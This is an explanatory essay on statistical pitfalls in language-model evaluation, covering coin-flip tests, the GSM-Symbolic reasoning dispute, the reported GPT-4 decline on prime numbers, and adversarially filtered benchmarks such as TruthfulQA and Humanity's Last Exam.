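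An uneven split has the opposite effect. When the researchers asked a small version of Llama 3 to put spaces between the letters, neighboring flips differed 65% of the time. When they asked for the letters without spaces, the figure fell to 38%, which they interpret as a preference for runs. But independent flips of a coin that lands on one side 74% of the time would also alternate about 38% of the time, so the alternation rate alone cannot show whether the model preferred runs or just one of the letters. Either way, changing the format turned too much alternation into too little, so a claim that the model "over-alternates" describes its behavior under particular prompts.

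Part of the pattern also comes from a setting called *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable word. If it gives heads a 51% chance, it answers "heads" every time, so a skewed result is weak evidence that its probabilities are wrong. At temperature 1, the model draws words according to their probabilities, so a skewed result is stronger evidence. Llama 3 answered "heads" in all 660 single flips at temperatures from 0 to 1.

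The researchers discarded responses with too few readable flips and asked again, which could have caused a selection effect. At temperature 1, they discarded 78% of GPT-3.5's responses. But they discarded no more than 10% of GPT-4's and Llama 3's responses at the temperatures they give figures for (0, 0.5 and 1), which is too few to have caused the excess alternation in those models' sequences.

Writing such sequences is less clearly a failure of reasoning. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the right output depends on the goal. If the goal is to imitate a random process, every sequence should be equally likely, but if it is to imitate a person, some excess alternation is correct. Assigning patients to treatments requires a random process, so these models would do it badly. Finding out whether the models also believe that tails is more likely after a run of heads requires asking them.

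### What to expect after three heads

If a coin is fair and its flips are independent, the chance of heads after three heads is 50%. If the coin's bias is unknown, the three heads are evidence about it. Suppose that, before any flips, the coin's chance of heads, *θ*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The chance of three heads in a row, averaged over *θ*, is the integral of *θ*³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4. The chance of four in a row is 1/5. The chance of a fourth head after three is therefore (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5.

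Laplace's rule gives (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance of heads after *h* heads in *n* flips. Under the rule's assumptions, a model that has seen three heads in three flips and assigns an 80% probability to a fourth is reasoning correctly. An analyst who took 50% as the correct answer would mistake this for a false belief in streaks.

Even a small doubt about whether a coin is fair can change predictions of the next flip. Suppose a reasoner is 99% sure that a coin is fair and, if it isn't, considers every bias equally likely. After three heads, the reasoner should put the chance of another at only 50.6%. After ten heads, the figure is about 70%, because a fair coin rarely lands heads ten times in a row.

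If coin flips are independent, seeing heads should never lower the expected chance of heads on the next flip, whatever someone believes about the coin's bias. A model that assigns a higher probability to tails after a run of heads is therefore committing the gambler's fallacy, which is an error whether or not the coin is fair. Assigning a higher probability to heads is an error only if the coin is known to be fair.

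### What models predict

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also measured the probability that five models gave to heads after short histories of flips. The table compares these probabilities, in percent, with the two standards.

| Flips so far | Fair coin | Laplace's rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 50 | 67 | 37 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 55 |
| HH | 50 | 75 | 32 | 0 | 43 | 38 | 72 |
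| HHH | 50 | 80 | 38 | 0 | 58 | 69 | 39 |
| HHHH | 50 | 83 | 57 | 0 | 74 | 74 | 27 |

Only GPT-4 consistently predicted tails, each time with a probability close to 100%. After three or four heads, the two Llama models gave heads more than a 50% chance. This was an error because their prompt specified a fair coin, but for a coin of unknown bias the probability would have been too low. Gemma 2 favored tails after four heads, which looks like the gambler's fallacy, but it also favored tails after four tails, giving heads only a 21% chance. The instruction in its prompt was just "Flip a coin", which doesn't specify whether the coin is fair. The figures vary erratically as the streak grows, and because each model was tested with only one wording, they may partly reflect the prompt.

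These probabilities also come from asking a model to continue a list of flips, which is close to asking it to write a sequence. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked for a probability directly. Their prompt describes 150 tosses of an unbiased coin, the last of which was heads, and asks for the chance of tails on the next one. The correct answer is 50%, and GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave it in all 100 attempts. A model can apparently give the right probability when asked and still write sequences that alternate too much.

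This is good evidence about that question, but the question is easy. It mentions only a single head, so it can't detect a fallacy that appears only after a long streak. All 100 attempts used the same wording, so they can't show how the models would answer if the question were worded differently. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

### A bias battery without a coin

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the biases of language models into four families and lists the gambler's fallacy under "Information Processing & Salience". It reports that all three models tested were biased in every family. But to measure the family that includes the gambler's fallacy, it used an existing data set in which models compare two answers, and scored how often the choice depended on which answer came first. The rates ranged from 30% for GPT-4o-mini to 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. They may show a real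 order effect, but they are not evidence about coin flips.

Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hagendorff and colleagues as evidence that GPT models commit the gambler's fallacy, but according to that paper's title, reasoning biases "disappeared in ChatGPT". Huang and colleagues also repeat the 1985 conclusion that basketball streaks are consistent with chance, without mentioning that it was later corrected.

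The distinction between a known and an unknown probability also matters for their test of judgment. In one of their example prompts, a company's diagnostic tool has recently failed, and the model must estimate how likely another company's new diagnostic equipment is to fail. They compare answers with and without such a "bias trigger" and count a shift of more than 10 percentage points as bias. But when the failure rate is unknown, a similar product's failure is evidence about it. If the two products were as alike as two flips of the same coin, Laplace's rule would raise the chance of failure from 1/2 to 2/3, a shift of 17 points. Real products are less alike, so the rational shift is probably smaller, but we can't assume it is always below 10 points.

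### Learning from flips in the prompt

Newer studies make the unknown bias part of the task. The prompt in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) states that the coin has "an unknown fixed probability of heads" and that its flips are independent given that probability. The answer is therefore not automatically 50%, but Laplace's rule also requires assuming that every bias is equally likely.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly update as probability theory requires when they see flips of a biased coin. Most of their errors came from what they expected before the first flip rather than from how they responded to the evidence. The flips also influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did. This complicates tests in which the prompt calls the coin fair. A model that sees many heads may start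 to expect more of them, which is reasonable unless the prompt's statement is certain.

*BayesBench* (2026) compares models with Laplace's rule. The models receive 100 flips, one at a time, of coins that land heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Their predictions usually move in the right direction. Smaller models often stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often move too close to 0% or 100%, which the study calls overconfidence.

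The overconfidence may be partly an artifact. The prompt includes the instruction "Predict the next flip", and the analysis treats the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's chance of heads. After 60 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule puts that chance at about 60%. But the best way to predict as many flips as possible is to answer "heads" every time, which would be right about 60% of the time. Answering "heads" in only 60% of cases, to match the coin, would be right about 52% of the time. A model with an accurate estimate can therefore give a near-certain answer. Asking the model to state the chance of heads as a number would help show whether its estimate is overconfident.

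## Accuracy compared across two sets of questions: the GSM-Symbolic dispute

A language model may do well on a published test because its training data included the answers. Researchers check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new ones. A lower score on the new questions may mean the model had memorized the old ones, but it may also mean that the new ones are harder or that the first score was high by chance.

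In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) argued from such a comparison that language models do not genuinely reason. Two other groups have since reanalyzed the comparison and found real problems with it, but some of their own conclusions are stronger than the data support.

### The original study

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, into templates. The names and numbers in a template can change, but the steps of the solution stay the same. In one original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. The model must work out that there are 14 balls. In one variant, 31, 8, 9 and 62 become 71, 47, 30 and 238.

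The researchers generated 50 variants from each of 100 templates, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. Each prompt included eight other problems with worked solutions. Nearly all the models ran at temperature 0, so their answers to a given question did not depend on chance.

For 22 of the 25 models, average accuracy was lower on the variants than on the originals. Mathstral, a small model trained for mathematics, fell from 80% to 74%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that accuracy fell because models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solutions from their training data.

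### How precise is a score on 100 questions?

If a model has probability *p* of answering each of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A model whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96%.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) used this formula in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* to show that the variation between the 50 sets was unsurprising. For Mathstral, which had an accuracy of 74%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the actual standard deviation was only 3.5. The scores varied less than the formula predicts because every set contained one variant of each problem, so no set had more than its share of hard problems.

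The formula also explains another of the original findings. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added one or two clauses to the problems that required extra steps, accuracy fell and scores varied more between sets. They took this as a sign that matching patterns had become harder. But *p*(1 − *p*) grows as accuracy falls toward 50%, whatever the reason for the fall, and shrinks below 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored 24.5% on the easiest version of the problems and 1.5% on the hardest, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 3.9 points to 1.6.

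Analysts usually calculate a 95% interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Such an interval should contain the true accuracy in 95% of tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which it did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The method fails completely when a model answers every question correctly, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width, even if the test had only 20 questions.

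Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest true accuracy that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the score. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

GPT-4o answered 95 of the 100 original questions correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval is 95 ± 4.3, or 90.7% to 99.3%. The Wilson interval is (0.9692 ± 0.0468) / 1.0384, or 88.8% to 97.8%. The usual method wrongly rules out a true accuracy of 89% because it uses the standard error for 95% accuracy, which is 2.2 points. At 89% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 points, so a score of 95% is within 1.96 standard errors.

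### Three tests of the same drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for statistical significance in a later version of their paper, and most of the drops were clearly significant. Mathstral's scores on the 50 sets have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.5/√50, or about 0.5 points, and a drop of 6 points is 12 standard errors. But the researchers treated the score on the originals as exact, even though each original is only one version of its problem. If the originals are no different from the variants, their score should have the same standard deviation as any other set's, about 3.5 points. The drop is then only 1.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least that large in either direction about 9% of the time.

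After allowing for the error in both scores, Ivanova and colleagues found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. They also tested whether the models did worse as a group. Since related models tend to make similar errors, they used one model from each of seven families, first the largest and then the smallest. Chance would produce a result as extreme as theirs 4.7% of the time for the largest models and 7.8% for the smallest. They called this weak evidence of a real drop.

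However, their test of individual models was too cautious. They had only total scores, so they had to treat the originals and the variants as unrelated samples. Both sets come from the same 100 problems, so pairing them would have removed some of the random error. For Mathstral, an unpaired test would put the probability of such a drop by chance at about 17% instead of 9%.

Two of their four significant results may also come from mistakes in the published table. It gives identical averages and standard deviations for the two versions of Gemma 7B, and for the two versions of Llama 3 8B, although each pair had scored very differently on the original questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran these models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. Gemma 7B fell from 48% to 47.7% in the rerun, compared with 50% to 25.6% in the table. Llama 3 8B got worse by 7.6 points,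 whereas the table showed it improving by 13.6.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner that solves a problem once should solve every variant of it, so its score should hardly vary, and they count the variation between sets as a failure in itself. This standard is defensible, but it changes the claim, because sensitivity to names and numbers does not show that a model is less accurate on new questions than on old ones.

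Some of their evidence for the new claim may also reflect regression to the mean. They took the original problems that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and found that it missed some variants with different names. Any model that misses a few variants of each problem would do worse on the second test, even if the variants were no harder.

### Variants of one problem are not independent

Fifty variants of a problem provide much less information than 50 different problems, because a model that answers one variant correctly will probably answer the others correctly too. Statisticians call each group of variants a *cluster*. With clusters of *m* questions, the equivalent number of independent questions is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster.

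When Długosz and colleagues reran Mathstral, it scored 75.1% on the variants, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between sets. Comparing this with the 4.3 points expected from independent questions gives a *ρ* of about 0.46. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.46, or about 23.5, so the 5,000 variants provide about as much information as 210 independent problems. Mathstral's score therefore has a standard error of 3 points as an estimate of how well it does on problems of this kind, compared with 0.6 points if the variants are treated as independent.

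To compare originals with variants, Długosz and colleagues used a *mixed model*, which estimates one effect shared by all the problems while letting the problems differ in difficulty. It works with odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

log(odds of a right answer) = a + b × variant + u

Here "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, so *b* measures the effect of switching to variants. The *random intercept*, *u*, has a different value for each template, higher for easier problems, and these values are assumed to follow a bell curve. An easy problem therefore raises the expected score on both its original and its variants, and its easiness does not count as a difference between them.

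Switching from the original problems to variants multiplied Mathstral's odds of a correct answer by 0.47. If it had an 80% chance of solving an original problem, its odds would fall from 4 to about 1.9 on a variant, which is a 65% chance. The 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.19 to 0.96, so the chance on that variant could be from 43% to 79%.

The researchers obtained these intervals by *bootstrapping*. They drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, refitted the model, and did this 2,000 times. They drew whole templates rather than single questions so that the variants of a problem stayed together.

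The researchers tested 20 of the original 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that they could not get to run. Eight did significantly worse on the variants. One was Mathstral, with a *p-value* of 0.042, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least that large 4.2% of the time. An unpaired test of the same scores would have given about 0.11. The researchers had first tried a quicker way of fitting the mixed model, which gave significant drops for two more language models, but one of those fits did not converge.

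### Eight models or one?

Running 20 tests may well produce a false positive, as with the separate tests of 25 basketball players. Długosz and colleagues therefore also applied the *Holm correction*, which keeps the chance of any false positives at 5% or less. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05.

Only Microsoft's phi-2 passes. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 39.7%, with a p-value below 0.001 even after the correction. The next smallest p-value was 0.013, for Phi-3.5-mini, and multiplying it by 19 gives about 0.25. Długosz and colleagues report the corrected values in an appendix but mention only the eight in their abstract and conclusion.

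After the Holm correction, we can be confident of a drop for one of the 20 models, but this does not show that the other 19 have none. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20.

The shift in the same direction across so many models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them answered the same 100 original questions and nine of the 20 belong to Google's Gemma family. The agreement makes it unlikely that each model was separately lucky, but it could also arise if the originals happened to be easy versions of their problems, since every model would then do better on them.

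The individual tests had low statistical power. Mathstral's p-value implies a standard error of about 3.4 points for the difference between its two scores, so a real drop of 5 points would be significant only about 30% of the time. If all 20 models had a real drop of 5 points, we would expect about six significant results. Długosz and colleagues found eight and concluded that the drop was "strikingly less prevalent" than the original study implied, but their count is just as compatible with a moderate drop in every model. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect was also the mistake in the 1985 basketball study.

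Generating more variants would hardly help, because most of the error comes from having only one original per template. Researchers would need about 360 templates for 80% power to detect a 5-point drop in a model like Mathstral. The GSM8K test set has enough originals, with 1,319 problems, but someone would have to turn them into templates.

### Were the variants harder?

The variants contain larger numbers than the originals. In the template for the toy problem, the total ranges from 100 to 500, but the original total was 62, so the template cannot produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how the larger numbers would affect the accuracy of a model that always chose the right operations. They measured how often two models got plain additions right, then calculated each model's chance of getting all three of the problem's calculations right with the template's numbers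 and with smaller ones. For Phi-3.5-mini, the larger numbers lowered the chance from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's reported drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the numbers in the two sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The result was 0.12, meaning that for some cutoff, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points higher in the original questions. They calculated a p-value below 0.001 by assuming that numbers from the same template are independent, so it is probably too small. They say the result contradicts Mirzadeh and colleagues, who wrote that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". Mirzadeh and colleagues did acknowledge that the variants have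 more three-digit answers, but argued that modern models can handle numbers of that size.

Some evidence supports that argument. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that one version of Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions, and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K, compared with 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right would fall from about 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors would then explain about 2 points of the reported 7.9-point drop.

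To test the effect of larger numbers directly, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. This total rises by 1 whenever a number becomes ten times larger. It is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for the variant with 238 toys. They then included this total in the mixed model for the eight language models with significant drops. The table shows how much switching to variants multiplied the odds of a right answer, before and after this adjustment.

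| Model | Before | After | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma 2B | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

After adjusting for larger numbers, four of the eight drops are no longer significant, and only phi-2's remains significant after the Holm correction. Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for the significance of half the drops. That is literally true but easy to misread, because a drop can lose significance without disappearing. Gemma 2B and Mathstral have the same adjusted multiplier, 0.49, but only Mathstral's is significant. Larger numbers seem to explain about half of Phi-3.5-mini's drop, less of the other three drops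 that lost significance, and none of the drops for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

### What happened with other prompts

The researchers also gave the eight models four new prompts. Two asked for solutions in words, with the worked examples phrased differently. The other two asked for a short program, which a computer then ran, so the model did not have to do the arithmetic. One prompt of each kind also required separate sections for the given quantities, the question and the solution.

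| Prompt | Average change from originals to variants, in points | Significant drops |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −9.2 | 8 |
| Words | −4.0 | 2 |
| Words, with sections | −3.2 | 1 |
| Code | +0.4 | 1 |
| Code, with sections | −1.3 | 0 |

The drop almost vanishes when the models write code, which suggests that arithmetic was responsible. But rephrasing the examples had already removed more than half of it. The researchers suggest that some of the models depended on the original wording, but regression to the mean could also explain the improvement. They had picked these eight models because of their large drops with the original prompt, so smaller drops were likely on any second test. They did not retest the other 12 models, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

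The result for phi-2 is too large to dismiss in this way. With the simpler code prompt, its 20-point drop became a 4-point gain, and its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%. When it solved the problems in words with separate sections, its accuracy still dropped by 17 points. This is good evidence that phi-2 could usually work out which calculations to do but often got them wrong.

Larger numbers cannot explain every such drop. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) changed the names and contexts of high-school problems but kept the numbers and answers. Of the 34 models tested, smaller ones lost 9–11% in accuracy, and stronger ones also did measurably worse. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports drops for more recent models on rewritten grade-school problems. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 2.8% to 12.2%, and every drop was significant. The size of the drop depended on how strictly the researchers filtered the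 rewritten problems, so no single figure describes how fragile the model is.

### Does arithmetic count as reasoning?

Both groups of critics say phi-2's drop in accuracy does not show a failure of reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues divide solving a word problem into two steps, translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and call the second step mechanical. On this view, the drop is real but isn't a failure of reasoning.

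Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and they connect this with the ability to apply known steps to larger inputs. A model that can add two-digit but not four-digit numbers would fail by that definition. But they also say they chose the number ranges to test logical reasoning, not arithmetic. If larger numbers caused part of the drop in accuracy, the test did not measure what they designed it to, even if the errors count as failures of reasoning in a broader sense.

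The two steps are also hard to separate in practice. In the variant with 238 toys, Mistral 7B Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 instead of the other way round, got −80, and responded that the problem contained an error. The same response therefore contains an arithmetic mistake followed by a failure to understand the problem.

If memorization caused the entire drop in a model's accuracy, its score on the original questions would be too high, and its score on the variants would be the better measure of its ability. The drop still would not show that the model cannot reason. In the rerun, the largest Gemma model solved 87.6% of the variants.

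### Irrelevant clauses

Accuracy dropped much more when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted those five kiwis from the total.

When an extra clause was added to the questions, accuracy fell from 85% to 18% for Phi-3-mini, from 95% to 63% for GPT-4o, and from 96% to 77% for o1-preview, the best of the models on these questions. Showing a model eight solved variants of the same problem that lacked the clause usually made little difference. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 drops were significant. Długosz and colleagues left these questions out of their study, so their criticisms do not apply to the strongest evidence in the original paper.

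Sampling error cannot explain drops of this size, but the answer marked correct might be wrong for some of the questions. Subtracting the small kiwis is a mistake, because they are still kiwis. But another question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left the donated items out of the calculation, and the researchers counted this as an error. A person might reasonably wonder whether the donation should change the answer, since the question mentions it.

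A March 2026 retest of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, suggests that ambiguity matters a great deal. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems, and accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then screened the clauses and kept only the 117 it classified as irrelevant. One rejected clause said that officials had later changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could well affect his total. On the 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

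The filter may have created a selection effect. If a language model calls a clause ambiguous whenever the clause makes it more likely to change its calculation, it will remove the questions that other models get wrong. The drops in accuracy were still indistinguishable from zero when Claude Opus 4.6 did the filtering and kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, but its filtering could have the same bias because it is also a language model.

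Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had people help create and check the irrelevant clauses. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, still lost accuracy when they added these clauses. This is better evidence of a real failure because it does not rely on a language model to decide what is irrelevant.

Qu and Gomes also examined the model's internals and traced the errors to the stage where it chooses operations. Strengthening a small set of its components corrected 51% of the failures. This rules out arithmetic as the main cause, but a model that reasonably treated a clause as relevant would also choose different operations. Whether the choice was a mistake still depends on how people would read the question. Giving the same problems to people and to the newer models would show which clauses mislead only models.

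## Selected questions and excluded answers

An analyst's rule about which questions or answers to include largely decided the result in three well-known cases: a report that GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognize prime numbers, tests built from questions that models had already failed, and a search for sexist analogies that could not return the neutral answer.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse as OpenAI updated it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task had 500 questions, each asking whether a number such as 17077 is prime and telling the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with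 the GPT-4 figures but later added that GPT-4's real ability had probably not changed.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%. A score of 2.4% therefore suggests that the model nearly always answered "no", whatever it knew about primes.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They reported in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and were mostly guessing. In one transcript, the March version of GPT-4 correctly listed the possible factors of 19997 but then, without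 doing any of the divisions, stated that none of them divides it.

But the composites were unusually hard. Each was the product of two primes and had no factor under 30, because Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. They used numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. Only 906 of the 16,907 composites in that range (about 5%) have no factor under 30. About two-thirds of all composites in the range are even or end in 5, so anyone can recognize them at a glance.

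Chen and colleagues revised their paper. They kept 500 primes and added 500 composites, this time drawn uniformly, so most had small factors. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The table shows the percentage scores some simple rules would get on each version of the test, assuming composites from the same range.

| Rule for answering | Primes only | Primes and hard composites | Primes and uniformly drawn composites |
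|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Always "composite" | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100 | 50 | 84 |
| "Composite" if there is a factor under 30, otherwise "prime" | 100 | 50 | 97 |

Someone who looked only at the last digit would match the March version's 84%. The March version may have done more than that, but its score alone is no reason to think it fully tested whether numbers were prime. The choice of composites also determines how far GPT-4 seems to have declined. The gap between the March and June versions is 95 points on primes alone and 33 points with uniformly drawn composites, and would be close to zero with the hard ones.

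The revised paper contains better evidence of a real change. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on the mixed set by 24.4 points in March but by 0.1 points in June. In the original test, the average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 821 characters in March to 4 in June, so the June version answered without showing any work.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. They asked GPT-4 how many happy numbers a given range contains. With an instruction to think step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version, which usually answered that there was only one. Without the instruction, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%. The decline therefore came from how GPT-4 responded to the instruction.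 This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that GPT-4's behavior had changed but nobody had shown a loss of capability, though they acknowledge that this distinction does little to help users whose prompts have stopped working.

Narayanan and Kapoor were also right to question the paper's test of programming, though they misdescribed it. Chen and colleagues had sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March version's solutions and 10% of the June version's. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the researchers had checked only whether the code would run, but the judge also tested whether it solved the problem. It rejected most of the June solutions because GPT-4 had put formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues removed these marks, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. With only 50 problems, that improvement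 would not be significant in an unpaired test, but there was no longer any apparent collapse in programming ability. The June version had still failed to follow the prompt, which asked for the code only.

### Tests made from a model's failures

Benchmark developers often keep only the questions that current models fail, because the best models score too close to 100% on easier tests. These *adversarially filtered* tests put the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Regression to the mean explains part of this disadvantage, since some failures were bad luck, but the filter also selects for those models' particular weaknesses, which other models may not share.

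TruthfulQA allows an unusually direct check because only some of its questions went through a filter. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested questions on that version and removed the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing them on the model.

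They scored each answer for truth from 0 to 1 and published averages for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. Subtraction gives the averages for the filtered questions. The table shows them as percentages for GPT-3 and for GPT-J, a similar model from another developer. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
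| GPT-3, 350 million | 28.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (used as the filter) | 14.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 23.8 | 28.7 |

On the 437 filtered questions, which were chosen to make GPT-3 fail, GPT-J scores more than 9 points higher for truthfulness than the largest GPT-3. The two are practically equal on the unfiltered questions, so nearly all of GPT-J's lead of about 5 points on the full set comes from the filtered ones.

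The filter also exaggerated the paper's best-known finding, that larger models are generally less truthful. From the smallest GPT-3 to the largest, the score falls by half on the filtered questions but by only a quarter on the unfiltered ones, where the largest version does not score lowest. But the filter did not create the trend. In a family of models that played no part in the filtering, the score on the unfiltered questions falls from 38.4% for the smallest model to 28.7% for the largest, GPT-J.

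Lin and colleagues also tested whether odd wording had caused the failures. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. This is good evidence that the models were repeating misconceptions. Replies such as "No comment" counted as truthful, so larger models could be less truthful and still give more useful answers. Of the largest GPT-3's answers, 18.2% were both true and informative, compared with 14.2% of the smallest one's.

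Models released soon afterwards did better on TruthfulQA, and the original trend did not hold for every later family. In three newer families, scores on a multiple-choice version rose with size again among the largest models. Their developers had made different changes. For example, one had trained its models to follow instructions, and another had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources.

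### What filtering does to a ranking

TruthfulQA used one model as its filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried 18 models as filters on four existing tests. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and repeatedly discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

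Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all the models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model did the filtering. The model used as the filter was affected most. No model rose in the ranking when it served as the filter, and nearly all fell several places, apart from the weakest, which had little room to fall.

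The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues note that some of this instability is expected, because all the models score close to chance on hard questions, and a few answers can then change a model's rank. Filtering also favored questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, so a low score on the filtered set can reflect doubtful answer keys as well as difficult questions.

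Phang and colleagues examined a set of questions whose writers had tried to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. The model later scored well below chance on the set. A score below chance is good evidence of selection, because lack of ability alone would produce a score near chance.

### Humanity's Last Exam

A much larger project, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), applied the same kind of filter using the leading models of 2024. It contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Before human reviewers saw a question, its author had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and on two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question requiring an exact answer could advance to human review only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right.

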